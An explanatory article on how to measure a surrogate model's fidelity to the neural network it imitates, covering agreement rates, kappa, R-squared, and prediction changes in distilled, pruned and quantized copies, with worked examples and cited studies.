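# How to Measure How Closely a Surrogate Model Tracks the Original Neural Network

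## What a surrogate is and what fidelity compares

A surrogate model is a simpler or more readable model that stands in for a trained neural network. People build some surrogates because they can't readily see how a network with millions or billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) reaches an output. They can follow a short decision tree and, to some degree, a version of the network with certain layers replaced by parts that a researcher can label. They build other surrogates only because a smaller copy takes less compute to run. Findings about any surrogate apply to the original network only as far as the two behave alike. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's behaviour matches the original's on stated inputs.

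### From an input to a prediction

Most fidelity measures compare the surrogate's outputs with the original model's. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For each input, it computes one number per class, called a logit, and a higher logit means stronger support for that class. Logits can take any value. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are therefore positive and add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the top prediction.

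A language model works the same way, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of classes. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", which an illustrative model continues with "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08, so its top prediction is "all". To write text, the model picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the step. It can also classify a sentence's sentiment if a user asks for it and checks whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability as the next token.

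Cross-entropy loss scores these probabilities against the true answers. For one input, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true answer, measured in nats. For a dataset, it is the average over all inputs. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

As an invented example, suppose an original network and its surrogate both classify a photograph as a cat, a dog or a fox.

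| Class | Original: logit | Original: probability | Surrogate: logit | Surrogate: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 0.665 | 1.2 | 0.472 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.245 | 1.0 | 0.386 |
| Fox | 0.0 | 0.090 | 0.0 | 0.142 |

Both models' top prediction is "cat". If the photograph does show a cat, the original's loss is −ln(0.665), or 0.41 nats, and the surrogate's is −ln(0.472), or 0.75. If it shows a dog, the losses are 1.41 and 0.95, so the surrogate's is lower. If one photograph of each kind produces these same logits, the surrogate's average loss (0.85) is slightly lower than the original's (0.91), even though its probability for "cat" differs from the original's by almost 0.2. Loss compares each model with the true label, so two models can have similar losses without having similar outputs.

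Another common quantity is the log-odds of two classes, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax denominator cancels. For cat against dog, the original's log-odds is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to study closed commercial models. Companies that sell access to these models reveal at most the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, but two of those are enough to compute a log-odds.

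### The kinds of surrogate

The oldest surrogates for neural networks are rule lists and decision trees. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes two ways to get them. The first treats the network as a black box, labeling a set of inputs with the network's own predictions and then fitting a tree to those labels. TREPAN, a method from 1995, works this way. The second derives rules from the network's weights. Lal and Mithal's own algorithm does this for small networks with categorical inputs, and its full rule list matches the network on every possible input. The full list can be long, with 12,802 rules for a network that predicts income from census data. Keeping only the 553 rules that apply to at least one training example lowers fidelity on test data to 99.2%.

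That trade is typical. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) write the general problem as minimizing the surrogate's distance from the original plus a penalty on its complexity. A rule list outputs only a class, so the natural comparison is whether that class matches the original's top prediction. A tree can also report the share of each class among the examples that reach a given leaf, which allows a rough comparison of probabilities.

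A local surrogate approximates the original only near one input. The best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), samples new inputs around the one of interest, collects the original's predictions for them and fits a simple model to those predictions (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*). The surrogate's outputs can be compared numerically with the original's probabilities near that input, but they are not always valid probabilities themselves. When Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, ran LIME with its own sampling on census data, 18% of the surrogates' outputs on held-out inputs fell below 0 or above 1. Such outputs can be compared using a squared difference, but not using measures that require valid probabilities.

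In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates for 32 clinical prediction models by querying them, without seeing their internals. Its surrogates differed from the originals by 0.126 in log-odds on average, compared with 0.186 for a human analyst's. Neural networks were the hardest to reproduce, although the researchers had expected tree models to be harder. The average difference for neural networks was 0.269, enough to move a probability of 0.50 to about 0.57.

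A distilled copy is a second, usually smaller, network that learns from the original's output probabilities instead of the true labels. A compressed copy is the original with some of its weights removed or stored less precisely. Both have the same form of output as the original, so they allow the widest range of comparisons: top predictions, full probability distributions, losses and generated text. Because both are networks, a researcher can also compare their internal activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) with the original's.

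Sparse autoencoders and transcoders replace parts of a network. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a small number of active features, which researchers then try to interpret. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace that layer. Neither produces the network's final output on its own, so researchers test one by splicing it in, which means running the original network with the surrogate's output in place of the component's real output. They can then compare the real and rebuilt activations at the splice, and the next-token probabilities or losses of the network with and without the surrogate. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) reports that earlier sparse replacements for layers significantly increased the network's next-token loss.

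In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended splicing by training transcoders to replace all the multi-layer perceptrons (the parts of each layer that process every token position separately) in an 18-layer language model. They kept the original attention layers, which move information between positions. The resulting replacement model is therefore part surrogate and part original, and its score reflects both parts.

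In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) object to this whole family because transcoders have a different mathematical form from the layers they imitate. This makes it hard to relate a transcoder's account of the network to the network's actual weights, or to predict how the network will behave on a different kind of text. They instead split the weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. They then test whether the output is preserved when they remove the pieces that should not matter for a given input, including in combinations chosen to change the output most. On a small language model with 67 million parameters, this method balanced sparsity and accurate reconstruction better than transcoders did.

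Some surrogates are trained independently of the original. Chlenski and colleagues asked when an open model, whose internals anyone can inspect, can stand in for a closed one from another company. Only the closed model's outputs are available, so the comparison is limited to outputs.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy is how often a model's prediction matches the true answer. Fidelity compares a surrogate's predictions with the original network's, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a network answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A perfectly faithful surrogate gives the same 100 answers, including the ten wrong ones. A different model that answers all 100 correctly is more accurate, but it disagrees with the network on the ten questions that someone investigating the network's mistakes would most want to see.

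*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy from fidelity in security research, where an attacker copies a model by querying it. An attacker who wants a free product needs accuracy, but fidelity matters more to one who plans to find inputs that fool the original, because the copy has to fail where the original fails.

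Lal and Mithal found that a surrogate can be nearly as accurate as the original network without reproducing most of its mistakes. On a dataset about whether cars are acceptable to buyers, their network was 96.2% accurate and a tree fitted to its predictions was 96.0% accurate. The tree matched the network on 95.1% of test inputs, but on only 38.5% of the inputs that the network got wrong. Because there were only two classes, the tree was right whenever it disagreed with one of the network's wrong answers. It therefore corrected about three fifths of the network's mistakes, and it made a similar number of new ones elsewhere. The tree would mislead anyone using it to debug most of the network's errors.

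High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy either, so the two need separate measurements. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities. Several tracked their network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data. A network's advantage over simpler models can lie in a small part of its behaviour, and a surrogate can miss that part while matching nearly everything else.

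### The four choices behind a fidelity figure

Ideally, a surrogate would provably match the original on every input. This is possible for some models. Vidal and Ferry, for example, describe algorithms that turn a large collection of decision trees into a single tree that computes exactly the same function. It is rarely practical for neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues showed that testing whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Almost all fidelity figures are therefore averages over a sample, and they depend on which inputs to use, which output to compare, which distance to apply and how to average the results.

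The evaluation distribution is the set of inputs and their relative frequencies. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest replacement model for the 18-layer network matched the original's top token on 50% of prompts. They drew the prompts from a varied public dataset but, to filter out uninteresting tokens, kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes many easy cases, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. It also removes every case where the original was wrong, so the 50% figure doesn't measure whether the replacement copies the original's mistakes.

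The output can be a top prediction, a probability, a log-odds, a loss or something internal. Top predictions omit the model's confidence, since, as Burger notes, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same label. Velmurugan and colleagues separate external fidelity, which compares predictions, from internal fidelity, which compares the processes that lead to them. Chlenski and colleagues measured something close to both on yes-or-no reading questions. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how each model's log-odds changed. Across pairs drawn from eleven models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the log-odds but only 0.45 for the effects of the deletions, so models that gave similar answers often depended on different sentences.

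A distance expresses the difference between two outputs as a number. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists many, including the share of matching labels, squared error, correlation and KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). A surrogate can score well on one and badly on another. If its log-odds are always half of the original's, the correlation between them is perfect, yet the surrogate is less confident. Correlation suits a researcher who cares about which inputs get higher scores than others, but it is a poor guide for someone who will act on the probabilities.

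Averaging fidelity over all inputs can hide weaker agreement within each class, which is easy to overlook. Chlenski and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.66 between the log-odds of Llama 3-8B, an open model from Meta, and GPT-4o, a closed one from OpenAI. It fell to 0.42 for questions whose true answer was "true" and 0.35 for those whose true answer was "false". Much of the pooled correlation came from the two models giving the same answer, and their levels of confidence matched much less closely. For datasets where one class is rare, the DFKI catalogue describes computing fidelity separately for each class, so that the common class does not dominate the score.

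An experiment by Burger shows how much the choice of test inputs alone can affect measured fidelity. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then picked 50 locations where the network was almost evenly split between the classes. Around each location, Burger fitted a simple logistic model to the network's outputs on 3,000 random points and tested it on 4,500 new points drawn the same way. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over all the test points, but 0.1094, about twice as large, over those within a distance of 0.3 from the chosen location. Both results used the same surrogates, output, measure of difference and method of averaging.

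The gap arises because only 4.3% of the test points fell in the inner zone. Another 17.4% were in a middle zone, where the error was 0.0838, and the remaining 78.3% were farther out, where it was 0.0437. Weighting each zone's error by its share of the points gives 0.0047 + 0.0146 + 0.0342, which equals the overall error up to rounding. The inner zone contributes less than a tenth of that total, although a local surrogate is supposed to explain that region.

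## Measuring how often a surrogate predicts the same label

The simplest measure of fidelity is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original network give the same top prediction. It needs no true labels or probabilities, so it works even for rule lists. Researchers who extract rules from networks usually mean this by "fidelity", as Zhou notes in *Rule Extraction* (2004).

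### From queries to an agreement rate

A global surrogate is meant to match the network across all of its inputs, not just near one of them. After fitting a tree or rule list to the network's own predictions, a researcher runs both models on held-out inputs, which were not used for fitting, and counts how often the labels match. If the models give the same label for 930 of 1,000 inputs, the agreement rate is 93%. The inputs are held out because a large enough tree could reach 100% agreement on the inputs used for fitting by memorizing their labels.

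An ordinary tree-learning algorithm divides its training examples at every split, so it has few left for choosing the lower splits. TREPAN, the 1995 tree method that Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoids this by generating more inputs and querying the network, which can label as many as needed. Before each split, TREPAN gathers at least 1,000 inputs by combining the training examples that reach that point in the tree with random inputs that satisfy every condition on the way there. It draws each feature's value for the random inputs from that feature's distribution in the training data.

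TREPAN also uses fidelity to set the order in which it expands leaves. For each leaf, it estimates the share of inputs that reach it and the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree, then expands the leaf with the largest product of the two. A leaf that receives 30% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 10% of them (0.03) is expanded before one that receives 5% and disagrees on 40% (0.02). This order raises the overall agreement rate quickly, but the tree can still match the network poorly on rare kinds of input, especially since Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 splits.

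They tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Craven and Shavlik call the trees close approximations of the networks. That seems fair for the voting records, but the tree and the network disagreed on one input in seven on the promoter task, which is to recognize the stretches of DNA where gene copying begins.

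Drawing each feature separately can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old patient who has smoked for 30 years, and the tree may use some of its few splits on them. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data, which captures some of the ways features vary together. For each split, they sampled new inputs directly from the part of the mixture that satisfies the conditions leading to that split. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards every input that fails the conditions, so it has few left for the deeper splits.

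Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than those from CART, a standard tree algorithm, in all twelve comparisons, though often only slightly. For a neural network trained on prostate cancer data, their tree scored 0.842 and CART's scored 0.820 on F1, a measure defined below for which 1 is a perfect match. Their trees were also more stable than born-again trees. When they extracted ten trees from the same model using 20,000 samples per split, pairs of trees had the same condition at an average of 67% of corresponding branches, compared with 25% for born-again trees.

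They also proved that, as the number of samples grows, the tree converges to the tree the same procedure would build with unlimited data. The proof doesn't cover how far that tree is from the original model, and the distance can stay large if the tree is small. The procedure is greedy, choosing one split at a time without looking ahead. Vidal and Ferry suggest reusing software that finds provably optimal small trees for ordinary data, with the original model's outputs in place of the true labels.

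Bastani and colleagues mainly tested their method on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained to predict diabetes risk. The tree they extracted from it had an odd rule that rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice that lowered their risk. Bastani and colleagues then confirmed that the forest had the same pattern. Any finding from a surrogate needs to be checked against the original model in this way, even when their agreement rate is high.

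### When one class is rare

Suppose that a bank's network screens 10,000 transactions for fraud, and that an analyst fits a surrogate to it. These invented counts compare their labels:

| | Surrogate flags | Surrogate does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flags | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Network does not flag | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The models agree on 80 + 9,780 = 9,860 transactions, so the agreement rate is 98.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points higher than the 98.0% that a surrogate would get by never flagging anything. The fitted surrogate flags only 80 of the 200 transactions that the network flags, or 40%, so anyone using it to learn what the network treats as fraud would miss most of the relevant cases.

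The quickest remedy is to report the trivial baseline too. Burger turns the comparison into a score called Target-Model Skill, which is 1 minus the surrogate's disagreement with the network divided by a reference predictor's disagreement with it. Burger measures disagreement as a mean squared difference, which equals the share of mismatches when labels are coded as 0 and 1. With the never-flag rule as the reference, the fraud surrogate's skill is 1 − 0.014/0.020 = 0.30, meaning it has 30% fewer mismatches than that rule. A score of 1 means exact agreement, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means the surrogate is worse than the reference.

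Per-class fidelity, the agreement rate within each class, is more informative. It is 40% for transactions that the network flagged and 9,780/9,800 = 99.8% for the rest. Another useful figure is the share of the surrogate's flags that match the network's, which is 80%. The surrogate therefore misses many of the network's flags but rarely adds false ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of the 40% and 80% figures, 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.53. The 9,780 transactions that neither model flagged don't affect it.

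The DFKI catalogue notes that researchers group inputs by either the network's label or the true label. Grouping by the network's label shows how often the surrogate flags the same cases that the network flags. Grouping by the true label shows how often the surrogate agrees with the network on real fraud, including fraud that the network missed.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance. Its formula is κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if each model kept its overall flagging rate but flagged transactions independently of the other. In the fraud example, both models would flag the same transaction 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of the time, and both would pass it 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 of the time. Pe is therefore 0.9704, and kappa is (0.9860 − 0.9704) / (1 − 0.9704), or about 0.53. The never-flag rule has a kappa of exactly 0 despite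 its high agreement rate, so kappa can be used to detect this kind of trivial surrogate.

However, kappa doesn't show whether the surrogate mostly misses the network's flags or mostly adds extra ones. If the two models' labels in the table were swapped, so that the network flagged 100 transactions and the surrogate 200, kappa would still be 0.53, but the surrogate would find 80% of the network's flags instead of 40%.

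Kappa also depends heavily on how common each class is. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) presents three tables with 90% agreement and kappas of −0.05, 0.44 and 0.74. The paper treats low kappas at high agreement as a defect and recommends the B-statistic, which stays close to the agreement rate in such cases. This seems like the wrong fix for surrogates. In the table with a kappa of −0.05, the two raters never agree on a case of the rarer class, and the low kappa is a useful warning of that. The B-statistic for the fraud example is 0.986, which hides the missed flags just as the agreement rate does.

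Comparing kappas across datasets can be misleading because kappa depends on how often the network predicts each label. A surrogate that matches 90% of the network's labels within each class has a kappa of 0.80 if the network flags half of all cases, but only 0.24 if it flags 2% of them.

A worse surrogate can get a higher kappa. In *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, Delgado and Tibau (2019) analyze tables in which one type of error grows while everything else stays fixed. In one table, two models agree on one positive and one negative case, and each labels five cases positive that the other labels negative. Agreement is 2 in 12 and kappa is −0.67. If one group of five grows to 150, agreement falls to 2 in 157, but kappa rises to −0.07. Delgado and Tibau prefer the Matthews correlation, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of 0/1 labels,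 which falls from −0.67 to −0.83. In their two-class examples, however, the reversal occurs only when kappa is negative, so it should rarely affect a surrogate trained to match the network. For the fraud surrogate, the Matthews correlation is 0.56, close to its kappa.

Kappa can also overstate how similar two models are when both are accurate. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, make independent errors, and use all four options equally often. They will agree on about 81% of questions, and because kappa assumes a chance agreement of only 25%, it will be 0.75, even though the models share nothing but their high accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a variant called CAPA that estimates chance agreement from the models' accuracies, which would lower this pair's score to about 0. To score well on CAPA, a surrogate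 must also match some of the network's errors.

It helps to check whether a reported kappa compares the models' answers or only whether each answer was right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) compares only right and wrong when it uses kappa on language models before and after quantization, which stores their weights less precisely. Two models that choose different wrong answers therefore count as agreeing. With many classes, a single kappa can also hide poor agreement on one class, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises checking each class's kappa separately.

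### Surrogates that do not always answer

Some surrogates don't predict a label for every input. A single rule applies only when its conditions hold, and a rule list may abstain if no rule fits or if the rules conflict. The agreement rate then covers only the inputs for which the surrogate predicts a label, so it means little without the coverage, which is the share of such inputs.

The DFKI catalogue describes measuring a single rule's fidelity by its precision, which is the share of the cases it covers where the network gives the same label as the rule. If one rule produces all of the fraud surrogate's flags, that rule has a fidelity of 80% and a coverage of 1%.

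Abstaining can raise fidelity without improving the surrogate. Suppose the analyst lets the fraud surrogate abstain on 500 uncertain transactions, all of which it previously labeled "not fraud", and these happen to include 110 of the 120 flags it had missed. It now answers 9,500 transactions and mismatches on 30, so its agreement rate rises from 98.6% to 99.7%, with a coverage of 95%. Its fidelity on the network's flags rises from 40% to 89%, because it now answers only 90 of those cases and matches on the same 80 as before. Coverage within the flagged class is only 45%, which shows that the surrogate skipped more than half of the flagged cases. The analyst could also count each abstention as a mismatch, which gives an agreement rate of 94.7%, or give every unanswered case a default label of "not fraud", which returns the rate to 98.6%. All of these figures are legitimate, but readers need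 to know which one they are looking at.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines coverage slightly differently for sets of local surrogates, as the fraction of test cases on which the local fit is acceptable. This fraction depends on a threshold that the researcher has to choose and report. The paper also recommends marking the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable, which helps a user more than a single average does.

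### When the output is a number

Exact matches are rare when a network predicts a quantity, such as a house price, so the usual measure of fidelity is R-squared. It is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's outputs to the variance of the network's outputs. R-squared equals Burger's skill score when the reference always predicts the network's average output. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that does no better than always predicting that average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

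If a surrogate's outputs are always half as large as the network's, their squared correlation is still 1, but R-squared is only 0.75 when the network's outputs average 0. R-squared also depends on how much the network's outputs vary. If a surrogate reproduces a network's house prices with a typical (root-mean-square) error of $5,000, and those prices have a standard deviation of $20,000, R-squared is 0.94. Within a neighborhood where the standard deviation is $6,000, the same error gives an R-squared of 0.31. Reporting the typical error in dollars as well makes it clear that the error is the same in both cases.

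*Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025), which presents the same study as *Faithful to What?*, uses R-squared to measure how closely a linear surrogate matches a neural network and calls the result the linearity score. For each of four datasets, Eshbaugh trained a neural network, a linear model on the same data, and a linear surrogate on the network's outputs. The first three columns of results give each model's R-squared against the true values, and the last gives the linearity score.

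| Dataset | Linear model | Network | Surrogate | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | 0.784 | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.919 |
| Concrete strength | 0.594 | 0.859 | 0.582 | 0.666 |
| California housing | 0.576 | 0.791 | 0.566 | 0.697 |
| Synthetic curve | −0.008 | 0.976 | −0.014 | −0.011 |

The surrogate for medical costs reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's output, but it predicted actual costs no better than the plain linear model. The network's whole advantage was in the 8% that the surrogate missed. A linear surrogate could hardly have done better, because linear regression already finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on its training data. Copying a network with a linear model therefore removes whatever the network gained from being nonlinear. Explaining why the network outperforms simpler models would require studying the remaining 8%.

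### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

By the early 2000s, most researchers judged extracted rules by four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether repeated runs produce rules that give the same labels) and comprehensibility. Zhou pointed out that fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network is wrong, because the rules can then match either the network or the right answer, but not both. Zhou had seen this conflict in an earlier algorithm, which produced either high fidelity with moderate accuracy or high accuracy with moderate fidelity, depending on its settings.

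The conflict is limited in size because two models' accuracies can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. The fraud surrogate's accuracy must therefore be within 1.4 percentage points of the network's. But the conflict occurs only on inputs the network gets wrong, and on those it can be large, as it was for Lal and Mithal's car data. Craven and Shavlik's promoter task also has two classes, so exactly one model was right in each disagreement. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of inputs, and the network was 3.0 percentage points more accurate overall, so the network must have been wrong and the tree right on about 5.7% of all inputs. Since the network was wrong on 9.4% of inputs, the tree corrected about 60% of its errors.

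Whether this is good depends on what the tree is for, which Zhou recommends deciding first. If the goal is a readable model to use in the network's place, the network is only a tool for building it, and researchers should ignore fidelity and judge the rules by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. If the goal is to understand the network, they should ignore accuracy and keep the other three criteria. The promoter tree is readable and only three points less accurate than the network, but it leaves out most of the network's mistakes, so it is more useful as a replacement than as a guide to those mistakes.

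In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, Bewley agrees with Zhou that there is no sensible compromise between the two goals. Bewley argues that a surrogate that outperforms the network is a bad result for someone studying the network, because it can hide the network's limitations.

Bewley also extends the argument to agents, whose actions affect the situations they face next. In earlier work by Bewley and colleagues, decision trees copied the behaviour of car-driving programs. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of actions on held-out data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. The held-out data came from situations that the original programs had reached. Even one different action can lead a copy into situations that those programs never met, and a high agreement rate on the held-out data doesn't show how well the copy will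 do there.

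## Checking whether equal accuracy hides changed predictions

Two models with similar accuracies can still disagree on many inputs. Researchers who compress or distill a network often report only that the copy is about as accurate as the original. That comparison misses changes that cancel out, as when the copy corrects one of the original's mistakes but makes a new one.

### How much equally accurate models can disagree

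Suppose an original network and its surrogate each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If they give the same wrong answers to the same ten questions, they agree on all 100. If the surrogate instead gets those ten right but misses ten others, they agree on only 80. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, so it can't distinguish a surrogate that gives all the same answers from one that changes a fifth of them.

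If two models have accuracies A and B, their agreement rate is at least A + B − 1, because they agree wherever both are correct. It is at most 1 − |A − B|, because a gap in accuracy requires at least that much disagreement. Lower accuracies allow more disagreement. For example, two models that are each 60% accurate can agree on as few as 20% of inputs.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* proves similar bounds for correctness agreement, its term for the share of questions that both models answer correctly. For two models with 60% accuracy, this share can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Even a perfect copy would score only 60%, so the score is hard to interpret without both models' accuracies.

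Accuracy can also make unrelated models look like copies. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 95% model agrees with the 55% model on at most 60% of inputs and with the 75% model on at least 70%, although neither is a copy of it. As a control, they train a second surrogate in the same way to imitate a different network, and measure how often it agrees with the original network. If the real surrogate agrees with the original no more often than the control does, its agreement comes from general accuracy rather than copying. In their experiments, the control's agreement was often nearly as high as the real surrogate's.

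### Fidelity and accuracy in distilled copies

A distilled copy can fail to match the original's predictions even when it is large enough to do so. Stanton and colleagues tested this by giving the copy exactly the same design as the original. With enough training images, the copy of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits agreed with the original on more than 99% of test images. For ResNet-56, a deeper network that they trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the copy's training data.

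Adding synthetic images raised the agreement rate but lowered the copy's accuracy. With few synthetic images, the copy was more accurate than the original, but it lost this advantage as it agreed with the original more often. A copy that matched every prediction would have had no advantage. When the original was instead a group of three networks with averaged predictions, which was more accurate than a single network, the copy's fidelity and accuracy rose together.

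A copy's size and design are weak evidence of its fidelity. This copy had enough capacity to match the original perfectly, since it could have used the original's own weights, but training didn't find such a match. In a test with a smaller network, Stanton and colleagues started the copy from a mix of the original's final weights and random ones. When the original's weights made up 37.5% or more of the mix, the copy reached nearly 100% agreement on its training images. At 25% or less, it settled on a different solution that disagreed with the original on many images. From a random start, increasing training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data raised agreement only from 79% to 83%.

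Fidelity and accuracy can rise together when the copy has little training data. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on a fraction of the original's data. In each pair, one network, the distilled copy, was trained on the original's probabilities and the other on the true labels. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 data, the distilled copy was 61% accurate and the label-trained network was 35% accurate. With all of the data, the copy's advantage was only 2 percentage points. Across several datasets and fractions, the more distillation raised agreement with the original, the more it raised accuracy, although agreement never reached 100%.

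The bounds on agreement help reconcile these results with the earlier ones. A network that is 35% accurate can agree on at most 61% of inputs with one that is 74% accurate, the level that label training reached on the full data. To agree more often than that, it has to become more accurate. Once the copy is as accurate as the original, as in Stanton and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives a related mathematical bound, which implies that if the original does much worse on new data than on its training data, a copy can have a much smaller gap only by diverging from the original.

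For language models, a copy's benchmark score is poor evidence of its fidelity to the original. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled large models into copies with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and correlated the copies' performance with how often their final answers matched the original's. The correlations were negative on all six mathematics tests, ranging from −0.09 to −0.63, but only two were statistically significant. On eight commonsense tests, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant. The analysis pools copies of different sizes, and size may affect both performance and agreement, so it doesn't show that making a particular copy more faithful would make it worse.

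### Compressed copies with nearly unchanged accuracy

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied which images are most affected when researchers prune a classifier, which means setting some of its weights to zero. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and found the label that each group predicted most often for each image. They then counted the images for which a compressed group's most common label differed from the uncompressed group's. These are some of their results for the roughly 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes:

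| Compression | Accuracy | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 1,819 |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 2,193 |
| 70% of weights removed | 75.02% | 3,073 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 5,136 |

Removing 30% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but the networks' most common label changed for 3.6% of images. Some of these changes may reflect ordinary variation between groups of trained networks rather than pruning, because about as many labels changed when the weights were stored in 16 bits, which barely alters a network. The increase to 5,136 images at 90% pruning is clearer evidence that pruning itself changes predictions.

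The affected images were harder than most. The uncompressed networks were 40% accurate on them, compared with 77% on the whole test set. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. Participants also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others, so some of the changed predictions involve images with no clear right answer. Hooker and colleagues compared groups of networks, so their counts show which images pruning tends to affect, but not how closely one pruned network matches one original.

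Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with their compressed versions. They counted correctness flips, questions that one version answers correctly and the other incorrectly. On MMLU, a set of four-option questions on many academic subjects, storing the weights of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 4 bits lowered its accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points but flipped 6.49% of its answers. About 3.3% of answers became wrong and 3.2% became right.

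This near-balance is surprising because a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the gap between the probabilities of a model's top two choices. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the gap on MMLU averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

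Their figures for a 4-bit version of this larger model show how the changes nearly cancel. The original answered 63% of questions correctly. Compression changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, or about 3.2% and 4.9% of all answers. Roughly half of the changed wrong answers became correct, more than the third expected by chance. So 3.2% of all answers became wrong and 2.4% became right, and accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

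The effect of these flips on longer answers is less certain. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' conversations out of ten, and the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 after 4-bit compression. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 after the same compression, and they attribute this rise to noise in the grading. They describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not make results visibly worse.

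Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in public test records. Across 1,707 comparisons, each comparing a compressed model with its original on one task, the median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 comparisons, but 128 of these had flips. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right. The records cover only models that people chose to submit or publish, so these figures may not be typical of compression.

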